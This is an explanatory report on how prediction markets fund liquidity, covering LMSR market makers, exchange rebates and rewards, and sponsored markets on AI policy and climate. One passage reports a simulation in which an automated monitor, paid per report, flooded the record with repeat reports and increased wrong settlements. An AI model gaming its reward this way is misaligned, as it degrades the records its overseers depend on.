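Paying for public news has some value, though. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) finds that prices on Kalshi react to public news at once, but that in thin markets they don't move far enough and then drift the rest of the way. A subsidy that gets the price there sooner helps readers, but that seems unlikely to be worth 97% of the budget for a question that nobody consults by the minute.

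The public-good argument also explains why so few people offer a subsidy. According to MEXC, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin counts "information buyers" among the few groups willing to lose money in these markets for long, and notes that people who paid nothing benefit too. Funders could share the cost. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (Bhaskara, Frongillo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to run several market makers in parallel as one. With the LMSR their b's add up, so ten funders could reach a combined b of $54,500 with a largest loss of under $9,000 each, though each would still prefer that the others paid.

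### Racing, waiting and bluffing

The LMSR pays traders for moving the price towards the correct probability, and it pays more for an earlier move than for a later one of the same size. Suppose the correct probability is 28%, and one trader moves the price from 20% to 24% before another moves it to 28%. Each has moved it four points, but the first trader's expected profit is 77% of the combined total.

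Paying for information that is about to become public can waste effort as well as money. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) gives the example of courtsiders, who sit at tennis matches and send out the score seconds before the broadcast shows it. The US Open threw out 20 spectators for doing this. Courtsiders' bets correct the price only moments before people watching on television could have done so.

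In one of Schoenebeck and colleagues' models, researchers racing to report first spend as much in total as the information is worth. Suppose an answer is worth $1,000, the first person to report it gets $1,000, and three researchers can each find it for $333. All three look for it, each with a one-in-three chance of the prize, and together they spend about $1,000. One of them working alone would have found it for $333.

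Sometimes traders instead have an incentive to wait. Suppose a bill needs the support of both a committee chair and a party leader, each with a 50% chance of giving it. One lobbyist knows what the chair will do and another knows what the leader will do. The market opens at 25%. With b at $1,000, the lobbyist who trades first expects to make $216, while the one who waits can combine both facts and expects to make $347. Neither wants to go first, so the price may stay at 25% even though the two together know the answer. A reply to llllvvuu's post describes this kind of standoff.

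Schoenebeck and colleagues give a case that looks more like an AI risk question. The event starts at 2%, each forecaster has a hint that is right 80% of the time, and under a quadratic scoring rule the third report earns more than the first or second. The first hint in favour raises the estimate from 2% to about 8%, while the third raises it from 25% to 57%. Under a logarithmic rule, hints of this kind are worth less on average the later they come, so the LMSR removes this particular reason to wait, although it doesn't help the lobbyists.

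A scoring rule guarantees honesty only from someone who reports once, so a trader who can trade again may gain by bluffing. Suppose an expert who thinks the probability is 28% sells until the price falls from 20% to 12%, with b at $1,000. If nobody reacts, the expert can buy the price back up to 28% and expect to make $18, the same as from an honest trade. If others mistake the sale for news and sell down to 10%, the expert's expected profit rises to $53, and the extra $35 comes from the people who followed. But if somebody buys the price back up to 20% first, the expert expects to lose $56. A thin market has fewer traders who might correct the price, but also fewer who might follow the bluff.

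Schoenebeck and colleagues propose two replacements. When the sponsor has a deadline, all forecasters report in a single batch and honest ones expect the same reward, so reporting early gains them nothing. When information loses value over time, each forecaster's reward is the amount their report adds to the value of the forecast at that moment. They prove that both designs lead forecasters to put in the right amount of effort, but only if the forecasters are alike and know how reliable each other's information is. Specialists on AI law differ, and the sponsor is usually trying to find out which of them are reliable.

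Stock exchanges have tried batches for a similar reason, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews the evidence. Clearing all the orders from a short interval at one price removes the advantage of being a fraction of a second faster, but no price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, prices became more efficient for small and medium-sized companies and hardly changed for large ones. That suggests batches do most harm in thin markets. The delay probably matters less for an AI policy question, since a day-old forecast is still useful.

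### Makers that change their depth

An LMSR with a fixed liquidity parameter b provides the same liquidity however much people have traded. If b is large, small traders can barely move the price on the opening day, when it is the sponsor's guess and least reliable. Months later, with many people trading, the same b may be too small to keep ordinary orders from moving the price sharply.

Abraham Othman, Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues addressed this with a liquidity-sensitive maker, in which b grows with the number of contracts that traders hold. If b is always 5% of that number, the maker starts shallow, can lose little and deepens as trading picks up. In return, it charges a margin. The "yes" and "no" prices add up to about $1.07 at even odds and $1.05 when "yes" is near 20 cents, which brings back the no-trade band. A later design by Othman and Sandholm adds an explicit charge for profit.

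Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues, in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, let the price depend on both the maker's obligations and the total volume. They show that many earlier designs are special cases of this framework, including cost-function makers and Othman and Sandholm's profit-charging makers.

These designs suit markets that will become busy, but they stay shallow in thin ones. If traders hold 26,000 contracts and b is set at 5% of that number, b is $1,300, and a trader who corrects the price from 20% to 28% can expect to earn about $24 before the margin. The sponsor's losses are small because it is buying almost no information.

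*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, treats the subsidy as a purchase of information and argues that b should fall once key facts are public, because the sponsor then gets them free. That rule suits a funder who wants research, whereas raising b with trading volume suits traders who want steady prices. For thinly traded AI questions, funding research makes more sense, which means putting the money in early.

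*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, July 2026) describes a maker that lets sponsors plan the timing of their losses. The three researchers observe that earlier work limited the total loss but did not address the prices and dates at which it would occur. They measure the rate at which traders with newer information take money from the maker's stale quotes. Their maker loses the same fraction of its remaining value at any price, and the sponsor can add or withdraw depth so that losses follow a chosen timetable.

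Paradigm's *pm-AMM*, an earlier version by two of the same people, models a question decided by a running score, such as a lead in votes. In this model, a maker with constant depth spends half of its subsidy in the last quarter of the market's life, because its expected value shrinks with the square root of the time left. In a two-year market that is the last six months, when the answer is least useful. Moallemi and colleagues work through a schedule that spends two-thirds of the planned loss by the halfway point, which requires depth to fall to under a third of its opening level by then.

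The uniform maker has two weaknesses for AI questions. Compared with the LMSR, it puts more depth near 50% and less near 0 and 100, so an AI disaster question at 3% would get little of the subsidy. Moallemi and colleagues accept that a sponsor who cares more about certain prices may want to distribute depth differently. Their model also assumes that news arrives in a steady stream, and Paradigm concedes that this doesn't fit a one-off surprise such as an earthquake. An AI accident is that sort of event, and the passage of a law is too, to some extent. The probability that a law passes drifts down for months and then jumps if a bill suddenly moves.

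Brahma and colleagues tested a different kind of maker, which treats each trade as evidence, much like the one in the Glosten-Milgrom model. It quotes a narrow spread while trades look as expected and widens it when they don't. To compare it fairly with the LMSR, they had people bet simultaneously on the horizontal and vertical movement of a point wandering across a screen, with a different maker running each market. For the same liquidity, the new maker had steadier prices and smaller losses. But its loss has no upper limit, which a charity with a fixed grant would find hard to accept.

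### Why the large venues use order books

Polymarket first used an automated market maker and now runs an order book. Singh (2025) compared the two in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich and found that supplying liquidity was much more profitable on the order book. Liquidity providers under the automated design hold contracts on both outcomes, and one of the two ends up worthless. Paradigm suggests this is one reason most prediction trading in crypto happens on order books, although automated makers handle most other trading on decentralised exchanges. Those automated makers trace back to Hanson's, according to Aldridge.

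To match a busy market at 50 cents, where a $10,000 trade moves the price by a cent, an LMSR would need b at about $500,000 and could lose up to $347,000. The two big venues have thousands of such markets. On an order book, trading firms supply the depth with their own money, hoping to profit, and can pull their quotes the moment news breaks. An LMSR follows a fixed formula, so it keeps selling at outdated prices until traders have bought enough to correct them.

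A venue can also invite outsiders to fund an automated maker in exchange for a share of the trading fees, an arrangement that Bhaskara and colleagues generalise. This works if there is enough trading, but the fees on a question as thinly traded as AI regulation would be almost nothing.

The venues moved to order books for reasons that apply to sport and elections, where plenty of people will quote prices without being paid. On a thin AI question, an order book may hold almost nothing, while an LMSR with b set to $1,000 would quote a price every day for a known maximum loss. A venue can also run an automated maker and let traders post their own orders alongside it, as *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade* proposes. The big exchanges have mostly kept the order book and paid people to post on it.

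## Paying traders to post orders

An exchange can pay makers for keeping orders near the current price, whether or not those orders are filled (liquidity rewards). It can give them part of the fee the taker pays on each trade (maker rebates). It can also sign contracts with firms that promise to keep quoting (designated market makers). Maker rebates are worth almost nothing in markets with little trading, such as those on AI regulation.

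### Rebates out of taker fees

Until 20 November 2026, Polymarket put a share of each market's taker fees into a daily pool for the makers whose orders had traded there. The share was 25% in Politics, Tech and most other categories, 20% in crypto and 15% in sport. Makers competed only with others in the same market, so the only maker on a neglected AI question collected the whole pool.

The pool was very small. If 1,000 contracts in a Tech market traded at 50 cents, takers paid $10 in fees and makers shared $2.50, or a quarter of a cent per contract. If a trader who knew the outcome bought 100 contracts at that price, the maker on the other side lost $50, which equals the rebate on 20,000 contracts.

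Since the switch, each maker has earned a percentage of the fees on their own trades, set by a volume tier. Polymarket calculates the tier daily from the maker's weighted volume over the previous 30 days. Standard rebates start at $200,000 of weighted volume, and a Tier 4 maker gets 15%. Polymarket can also run campaigns that replace the standard rates, so it could favour thin markets. The table compares the old and new rules for the same 1,000 contracts at 50 cents.

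| Category and date | Fees from takers | Rebate to makers |
|---|---|---|
| Tech or Politics, before the switch | $10.00 | $2.50, shared by everyone who made the trades |
| Tech, now | $12.50 | $1.88 for a Tier 4 maker, nothing below $200,000 of volume |
| Politics except elections, now | $2.50 | $0.38 for a Tier 4 maker, nothing below $200,000 of volume |
| Geopolitics, before and after | nothing | nothing |

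The AI regulation contract trades on Kalshi, but its volume can be used to estimate what Polymarket's rules would pay makers on a question of that size. About 180 contracts changed hands on that June day at 17 cents. Under Polymarket's old Politics rate, makers would have shared 25 cents. Under the new rate, a Tier 4 maker who was on one side of every trade would get just under 4 cents. Polymarket pays out only once a maker has accrued $1, which would take 26 days at that pace. About 5,400 contracts would trade in a month, so even if each counted as a full dollar, a specialist would need to be on one side of every trade in about 37 such markets to reach the first tier. Trades in fee-free markets don't count towards that tier, so quoting a question about an AI arms-control treaty may not help a maker reach it.

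Rebates have another limitation that higher volume would not remove. Under the old Tech rate, the taker paid 1 cent at a price of 50 cents and the maker received a quarter of a cent. Even if the maker passed on all of that through a better price, the taker was still three-quarters of a cent worse off than with no fee and no rebate. Only a 100% rebate would leave the taker no worse off. Polymarket offered that for three days in January 2026, on 15-minute crypto markets, and then cut it to 20%. Because a rebate only moves money from takers to makers, making it cheaper for an expert to trade at once than it would be with no fee requires money from somebody else.

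### Rewards for waiting orders

Liquidity rewards add money to a market. The exchange sets a daily amount for the market, regardless of trading volume, and divides it among the makers with orders in the book. Polymarket bases each maker's share on the size of the orders, how close they are to the midpoint, and how consistently the maker quotes compared with others. An order must stay in the book for at least 3.5 seconds to count.

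The formula in Polymarket's 2025 documentation gave each order a score of

score = ((v − s) / v)² × size

where s is the order's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that still earns anything. With v at 3 cents, a contract 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 and one 2 cents away scores 0.11. A maker who posts 500 contracts on each side, 1 cent out, therefore scores 222 points, while one who posts 1,000 on each side, 2 cents out, scores 111. The first maker takes two-thirds of the money with half the contracts. Polymarket sampled the book every minute and paid each maker according to their share of the points.

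Under the same formula, a maker's score was the lower of the scores for their bids and their offers. Someone who quoted only one side got a third of the points if the midpoint was between 10 and 90 cents, and none outside that range. That affects questions about AI disasters, which mostly trade below 10 cents. If the midpoint is 3 cents, a sceptic who offers to sell 100 "yes" contracts at 4 cents has to put up $96, and earns no reward without also bidding for contracts on a disaster they don't expect. Bidding for 100 contracts at 2 cents costs $2, so the rule is only a nuisance.

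In March 2026 Polymarket added more than $2 million in rewards for posting orders on the US college basketball championship. The main market on a single game carried $7,500 a day for the two days beforehand, then rewards at a rate of $60,000 a day during play, or $5,000 for a two-hour game. By June, traders had paid about $7,100 in total for the AI regulation contract.

A much smaller reward could narrow the spread in a thin market. Suppose somebody paid makers $10 a day on the AI regulation contract for the 255 days from April until it expired, $2,550 in all, and makers responded by bidding 22 cents and asking 23 for 1,000 contracts a side. The no-trade band would shrink from 12.4 points to about 6.3. The expert who put the chance of a law at 10% could buy 1,000 "no" contracts at 78 cents and expect to make about $86 after costs, compared with $16 in the thin book. At June's pace of trading,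 Polymarket's old rebate pool would have paid makers about $65 over the same period, and the new one about $10.

Any estimate of how much depth $10 a day would attract is a guess. Makers would have to put up $990 to quote that size, which costs them about $28 in interest. If the expert is right, they lose $120 on that one trade, equal to twelve days of rewards. The makers' losses therefore pass part of the reward money to the expert, and that part pays for information. The rest pays for quotes on days when nobody trades. An LMSR market maker, by contrast, loses nothing until a trader moves its price.

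The formula also pays makers for quoting close to the midpoint, even when the midpoint is a poor estimate of the probability. A maker who thinks a law has a 10% chance earns nothing for bidding 10 cents when the midpoint is 22.5 cents. If everyone quoting is there for the reward, they centre their orders on a price that their own orders created. Because makers divide a fixed sum, a maker with no rivals, which is most likely in a thin market, can collect all of it with the smallest order that qualifies.

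### Contracts with designated makers

A designated market maker agrees to keep a bid and an ask in the book, typically within a maximum spread, for a minimum size and for most of the trading day. In return, the exchange offers some mix of cash, lower fees and looser position limits. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) distinguishes these contracts from liquidity incentives and automated trading, and notes that Kalshi documents both a market-maker programme and a liquidity incentive programme.

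A contract with a trading firm can require it to keep quoting on days when quoting is risky, but the firm will charge for that promise. If it must keep offering 1,000 "yes" contracts at 23 cents when a Senate announcement makes them worth 60 cents, it loses $370 before it can change its quote. It may lose more if it has to keep quoting close to a moving price. A firm covering hundreds of sports markets can spread such losses over a lot of trading with casual customers. A single question on AI law attracts hardly any of those customers, so the fee would have to cover nearly all of the firm's losses and costs, including the time of whoever watches Congress.

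### How makers collect without helping

A maker who is paid by the day has a reason to post orders on ordinary days and withdraw them on important ones. A maker who earns $10 a day and would lose $370 on a surprise does better to withdraw on any day when the chance of a surprise is above 2.7%. The chance is well below that on most days in the life of an AI bill, but it may well be higher on the day of a committee vote, when readers most want a price. The 3.5-second minimum doesn't prevent this, since a program can cancel its orders well before a scheduled announcement.

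Something similar happens in much faster markets. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) cites evidence that Polymarket's market makers sharply cut the amount they offer to trade when a five-minute market is near its close and the result is still in doubt.

Paying for trades instead of waiting orders avoids the problem of quotes that are never there when needed, but it encourages people to trade with themselves or with friends. Polymarket US, the company's American exchange, has a programme that rewards standing orders when other traders accept them, from a pool of up to $250,000 a week. It can give extra weight to trades in periods it designates as volatile, for example by counting them at double their value. In its terms from February 2026, Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* capped each participant's payment at 10% of the week's money and at half of what the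 participant had paid for contracts. It also excluded trades with any one counterparty beyond 10% of the participant's total by value.

The counterparty limit makes fake trading with a friend much less profitable. If a maker buys $10,000 of contracts through standing orders, including $6,000 from one accomplice, only $5,000 counts. But the rule also penalises honest makers with few customers. If such a maker buys $10,000 of contracts in equal amounts from four people, only $4,000 counts. A maker specialising in AI policy might easily have only four customers in a week. These terms may have changed, since Polymarket US notified the regulator of amendments in March (Bulusu, 2026, *Polymarket amends incentive programme aimed at increasing liquidity*).

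Polymarket's main exchange instead deters fake trades by making them lose money. Someone who trades with themselves and pays $100 in taker fees can get back at most $60 as a top-tier taker and $15 as a Tier 4 maker, a loss of at least $25. But a maker with $190,000 of real volume still has a reason to fake the last $10,000 needed to reach a tier threshold, because reaching it brings rebates on all their later trades. Excluding fee-free markets from the volume count removes the cheapest way to do this, though a market with a fee rate of 0.01 is nearly as cheap.

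US regulators have noticed the same weakness. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) advised exchanges to work out what behaviour each incentive might encourage and to watch for it. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), the patterns to review include fake and pre-arranged trades that exploit thresholds and rebates, and the regulator recommends automated real-time alerts.

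### Whether the payments narrow spreads

There are few direct measurements of how these programmes affect spreads and depth. The closest is Qin and Yang's comparison of Polymarket markets before and after taker fees began. Rebates began at the same time, so the study's estimated 0.8-cent rise in spreads reflects the combined effect of fees and rebates. If rebates narrowed spreads, the effect was too small to offset whatever widened them. But the fee may never have applied to the markets the researchers could observe on both sides of the date, in which case those markets generated no rebates either.

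The switch on 20 November looks like a better test, since small makers lost their rebates at once while large ones kept some. But Polymarket changed its taker fees in the same minute, so anyone who compares spreads before and after will have to separate the effects of the two changes.

Dalen (April 2026) proposes a study that would record separately when each market gained a designated maker, became eligible for incentives and attracted automated traders, then compare it with similar markets that had not yet changed. Dalen also proposes measuring the share of any improvement in the quoted spread that reaches a particular group of traders. If rewards cut the quoted spread from 7 cents to 2, but slow traders' actual costs fall only from 7 cents to 5, they receive 40% of the improvement. Slow traders might do worst when news breaks, because the narrow quotes vanish before their orders arrive.

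Dalen runs the method on 320 simulated markets, with 57,600 observations, and finds that average trading conditions improve more than the conditions slow traders face in a shock. This isn't evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket, because Dalen built the pattern into the simulation, and the paper calls the exercise "illustrative rather than evidentiary". The paper is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. For AI questions, its distinction between scheduled and unscheduled news seems most relevant. A study could compare quotes around a known vote date fairly cleanly, but AI accidents happen without warning, so neither traders nor researchers know when to expect one.

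*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much better liquidity would be worth if a sponsor could get it. The sponsor divides a budget of 400 units among liquidity, gathering evidence and reviewing how contracts settle. Each simulated world has 60 possible contracts on whether a dataset will come out within 12 days. An LMSR provides the liquidity, and 30 simulated traders trade against it, some of whom read the evidence well, some badly and some slowly. The score is the total improvement in Brier score from the starting prices to the final ones, minus half a point for each contract that settles wrongly.

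Chen and colleagues then made one function ideal at a time. Improving liquidity raised the score by 0.37 when they did it first, but added nothing (−0.03) when they did it last. Improving evidence added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. So evidence helped more once traders could act on it, and liquidity helped little once the other parts of the market worked well. The trading rule may be part of the reason. Clearing orders in batches raised the score from 2.53 to 4.69 by itself, and could do some of the same job as a deeper market maker.

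The gain of 0.37 is the total for a whole simulated world, and it's less than the penalty for a single wrong settlement. If the sponsor listed all 60 contracts, the gain is about 0.006 per contract, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Chen and colleagues chose every parameter and say the numbers show the direction of effects, not their size in any real market. The 30 traders are there from the start, so, as in Maresca's experiment on interest, the results can't show whether the payment would attract anyone.

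Chen and colleagues also paid an automated monitor for finding evidence, either for each report it posted or only for new evidence. When paid per report, the monitor filled the record with repeats, and wrong settlements rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. An exchange makes the same mistake when it pays for trading volume, though Chen and colleagues concede that their result follows largely from how they built the monitor.

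### Who trades against a paid order book

Even a well-funded order book may not attract informed traders. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima model one event that trades on both an order book and an LMSR, and conclude that the informed traders go to the LMSR.

Suppose a contract is worth 20 cents and an announcement will make it worth either 10 or 30. Makers on the order book have to post their quotes before the announcement. A maker who offers "yes" at 25 loses 5 cents a contract to informed traders if the news is good, and no informed trader buys at 25 if the news is bad. Any bid or ask between 10 and 30 has the same problem, so a careful maker bids below 10 and asks above 30, where informed traders can't profit. The LMSR still sells at 20, so if the news is good, informed traders buy from it until its price reaches 30.

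Then the late buyers arrive, excited by the news and willing to pay 32 cents. The order-book maker sells to them, keeps the "no" side until the contract settles, and makes 2 cents on average. Some late buyers go to the LMSR instead and push its price above 30 cents, so the LMSR recovers part of what it lost to the informed traders. In the model, the order book therefore depends on people who overpay, while price discovery happens on the LMSR. A sponsor who funds a very large LMSR can draw all of those customers away from the order book.

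Much of the evidence for this account of makers comes from five-minute Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin will go up or down. Zang and colleagues collected 738,393 trades in 275 of these markets over about a day. Persistent makers ended about $45,300 ahead and retail traders about $66,700 behind. The makers earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled and the rest from buying and selling before that, which fits the idea that they hold the side others have underpriced. These contracts are also the only source for the finding that the direction of the mispricing depends on whether the price is trending or jumping back and forth.

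A different team analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion, covering the whole of Polymarket. In every category, accounts whose waiting orders ended up on the winning side made money, and accounts that traded against those orders lost money. The team thinks insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' returns.

Zang and colleagues say that makers in their Bitcoin sample received no rebate, so the profit can't come from being paid to quote. But according to Polymarket's changelog, its five-minute crypto markets launched in February 2026 with maker rebates, and the rebate on crypto markets was 20% of fees until November. If the sample's $10.38 million counts contracts at face value and all of them traded near 50 cents, makers could have received up to about $36,000 in rebates on top of their trading profit. They would still have gained at settlement, but some may have quoted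 more generously because of the rebate.

The central claim, that informed traders choose the LMSR, has not been tested directly, because neither dataset includes an automated market maker. It is doubtful how far the other results apply to AI policy. In a five-minute Bitcoin market, crowds of casual traders arrive all day and the maker gets paid within minutes. A maker who sold "yes" on the AI regulation contract at April's ask of 26 cents would have to tie up 74 cents for 255 days. A bill on training data also attracts hardly any of the late, excited buyers whose overpayment funds the maker in the model. Without them, the model implies that makers would quote very wide spreads or not quote at all, which seems to describe many AI order books. The model would also imply that a sponsor who wants informed traders should fund an LMSR, even if an order book with paid quotes looks busier.

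The model's evidence on markets with several outcomes applies better to AI markets, because it comes from events of all kinds on Polymarket and many AI questions ask which of several companies will be ahead. An order book prices each company separately, so a buyer of every "yes" contract pays each maker's markup. Zang and colleagues reconstructed 16,036 events with two to ten outcomes and found that the full set's cost above its $1 payout rose with the number of outcomes. They estimate that a full set costs about 5.5 cents more in a market on five companies than in a market on two. Nearly all of that difference comes from markups, and it disappears when the last trade in every outcome was for at least 100 contracts, so it seems to be specific to thin quotes.

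The midpoints are more reliable but still imperfect. Over a market's whole life, they add up to about $1 regardless of the number of outcomes. Between a month and a week before the result, however, their total drifts too high, by up to 7 cents more with five outcomes than with two. Correcting this ties up the most money for the longest time, and rewards for quoting near the midpoint don't free that money.

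## Sponsored markets on AI and other public questions

Exchanges put their reward money where it is likely to bring in more trading. Kalshi's biggest pools are on weather, sport and economic data, according to 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards*. An organisation that wants a forecast about AI law or AI risk can fund a market. A few people have tried this for AI and geopolitics, or sought funding to do so, but climate researchers have got furthest.

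### A pilot on Polymarket

In 2023 Ezra Brodey, a former head of markets at an exchange called Insight Prediction, raised $8,000 to subsidise markets on subjects such as AI and nuclear proliferation. The plan, which Brodey set out in *Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics*, was to run market-making bots on Polymarket, which charged no fees at the time. Brodey hoped the subsidy would lead Polymarket to list questions it would otherwise avoid, since exchanges don't like to display empty order books.

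US law kept Brodey from trading on Polymarket, so Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who isn't an American citizen, ran the bots. They put $6,040 into six markets.

| Market | Money put in | Result in Brodey's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cuts the land bridge to Crimea by 1 November | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| The "room-temperature superconductor" LK-99 is real | $1,210 | −$938 |
| North Korea tests a nuclear weapon | $805 | −$454 |
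| Military intervention in Niger | $455 | −$28 |
| Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire in 2023 | $305 | −$41 |
| GPT-4 has 500 billion or more parameters | $305 | +$11 |
| Total | $6,040 | −$4,391 |

The land bridge market caused two-thirds of the loss. The bots still held some 18,000 contracts there, which they had bought for about 16 cents each. The contracts were trading at 5 cents, so the holding was worth about $900, but the accounts listed it at $9, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Ukraine didn't cut the land bridge in time, so the contracts ended up worthless anyway.

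Brodey credited the subsidy with $76,292 of trades, or $17.37 for each dollar of the $4,391 loss. Per dollar the bots put in, the figure is about $12.60. Neither figure measures whether the prices became more accurate, and some of the trading would have happened without the subsidy. Brodey thought Polymarket would very probably have listed the superconductor and North Korea questions anyway, and those two took a third of the money.

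The land bridge money may also have bought little information. The bots kept buying "yes" as the Ukrainian counteroffensive stalled and the price fell, so much of the $2,942 probably went to traders who read the day's news first. After talking to Zvi Mowshowitz, a professional market maker, Brodey concluded that bots suit fast-moving stories on which the sponsor wants a price at all times. For slower questions, Brodey would rather pay a full-time trader to offer large amounts at regular intervals and stay out of the market when news breaks.

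### What Polymarket would list

Brodey wrote the rules for three questions that Polymarket agreed to list, the two on Ukraine and the one on Niger. Later the company's leadership wanted very short questions that might go viral, and turned down some questions it had already accepted. Contracts on Libyan elections and an Iranian nuclear deal existed on the blockchain but never appeared on the site. Brodey particularly wanted a market on AI regulation but never got one. The only AI question in the pilot was already on the site, and it received 5% of the money.

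These choices made the subsidy less effective. Polymarket preferred dramatic questions with early deadlines, and automated market makers lose money fastest on those. A question about AI law, where the price drifts for months, would have lost the market makers less money and given readers information that newspapers weren't already covering every day. Schwarz argues in Asterisk that a story must already be big to attract enough traders for a useful price.

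Brodey rated the project 8 out of 10 and thought a bigger subsidy would have had more influence with Polymarket. The project also took about 40 hours of Brodey's unpaid time and $800 for a developer. The blogger Scott Alexander judged it much more harshly. He offered $558 for a share of its impact certificate, a tradable claim on the credit for its results, at a price that valued the whole project at $600.

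### Paying for rewards instead of bots

In 2025 an active Polymarket trader asked funders for $55,000 to pay liquidity rewards of $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months. Polymarket was then spending about $17,000 a day on rewards across the site. It had around 25 AI markets, and the one on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad got $5 a day in rewards.

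The trader argued that the most profitable people on Polymarket ignore markets too thin for sizable trades, even when the price looks wrong, because checking it isn't worth their time. Deeper markets would therefore attract research as well as orders. The trader also expected market makers to be fairly safe on AI questions, because the probability of something a year away doesn't usually change much from day to day.

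The plan would have spent $5,500 on each market, almost as much as traders had paid for Kalshi's AI regulation contract from its launch to June 2026. It is unclear whether anyone provided the money. Polymarket had no formal way to accept it at the time, though an employee was interested.

Polymarket has since started letting sponsors add money to a market's liquidity rewards. If a sponsor deposits $1,000 and sets a limit of $100 a day, for example, Polymarket adds $100 a day to the market's rewards for ten days, according to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* now splits makers' earnings into "native" rewards, which the exchange pays, and "sponsored" ones. Van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* says anyone can fund any market this way. According to a spring 2026 essay on AI markets, Kalshi might soon offer something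 similar.

This feature would have let Brodey avoid the bots, and the sponsor never holds a contract. But the feature adds depth only to existing markets, so Polymarket still decides whether there is an AI regulation question to sponsor.

Much of the early use had little to do with neglected questions. Struct's *Markets with Rewards* lists the programmes active in early April 2026. The market on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a ceasefire by 7 April had 15 sponsors and $152 in rewards, and people had traded $49.2 million there in a day. A market on a tennis match had three sponsors and about $2,400 in rewards.

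*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by the head of Sentinel, a group that watches for large-scale catastrophes, considers a much larger sum, $1 million of liquidity for each of 100 Polymarket questions about AI. It concludes that this would be worth doing if money were plentiful, but that a few specialist forecasting organisations could do a good job for less than $100 million.

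### A $10 million programme on AI and jobs

In 2026, Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, and Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for $250,000 on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, to design markets on AI's economic effects. Over four months they would interview exchanges and market makers, work out the legal position, draft contracts and estimate the size of the subsidies needed. The money would not fund the subsidies themselves. They estimate that the full programme would cost around $10 million. The Manifund page shows nothing raised so far.

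*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues for such a programme. It proposes contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, so that a student choosing a degree or an official planning a retraining scheme could look up a forecast. The contracts would pay out based on the yearly figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for about 830 occupations. They would forecast employment whatever the cause of any change, because nobody can observe how many jobs AI has removed.

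The essay gives four tests for a good contract. Anyone must be able to check the result, the data series must last, the outcome must be too big for a trader to influence, and people must care enough to trade. The AI regulation contract does well on the first three but badly on the fourth.

A $10 million budget would provide about $4,000 per contract if it funded one employment contract for each of 830 occupations at three horizons, or about 2,500 contracts. That is less than the 2025 proposal would have spent on each market in six months, so a real programme would have to pick a few dozen occupations. Traders in the five-year contracts would also lose the interest their money could earn elsewhere. If that rate were 4% and the exchange paid nothing, the lost interest alone would create a no-trade band about 22 points wide, and a tighter bid-ask spread would not reduce it.

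The essay names AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists as the natural sponsors, but says nobody knows how much sponsorship is enough. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that the site already runs a tournament on labour automation with a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid professional forecasters. That tournament is the obvious benchmark, because Fradkin and Karger consider the markets a failure if they add little to what other methods provide.

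### Markets that hand out the stakes

A sponsor can also give traders the money they bet with. Manifold Markets, a play-money site, planned a version of this in 2022. Traders would send their winnings to charity, a $10,000 pool would match donations in the first round, and charities would later fund the matching in return for forecasts they needed. An AI safety charity could use this arrangement to buy a forecast on a bill. Manifold asked a foundation for $1 million to $2 million. One sceptic replied that the scheme would attract only traders who were already altruistic and would take up much of their attention.

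Climate researchers have taken the idea much further. *Prediction-market innovations can improve climate-risk forecasts* (Roulston, Kaplan and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2022) proposes that on specialist subjects the sponsor should provide the money and the traders only information. Each invited participant receives credits that represent a share of the sponsor's funding and uses them to trade with an automated market maker, risking none of their own money.

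This leaves an expert on AI law with only the cost of research. It removes the spread, the fee and the cost of waiting, which together made up the 12.4-point no-trade band on Kalshi.

The investment firm Winton Group backed the first trial in 2018. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2024) describes six markets on the UK's monthly temperature and rainfall, each divided into 5,207 possible combinations. Each of the 28 invited university teams received 1,000 credits. The top ten won cash prizes ranging from £10,000 for first place to £1,000 for tenth, a total of £55,000. The teams made 23,284 trades after the opening auction, and all six markets converged on the right answer as each month went on.

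The prizes were fixed, so the sponsor paid £55,000 however much the automated maker lost in credits. With fixed prizes, however, a team in fifteenth place near the end has nothing to lose by betting wildly, and the organisers acknowledge that this weakens the incentive to trade on honest beliefs. After two months, they began closing each market on the last day of its month, before the official figures came out, so that nobody could win a prize by trading on published figures.

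Winning took skill at trading as well as forecasting. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Andrew McRae, then a researcher at Oxford, entered alone and beat a team of about six colleagues whose model he thought was probably better than his. He wrote programs that traded faster and looked for underpriced outcomes rather than the most likely ones. The sponsor may therefore have been paying for trading skill rather than better weather forecasts.

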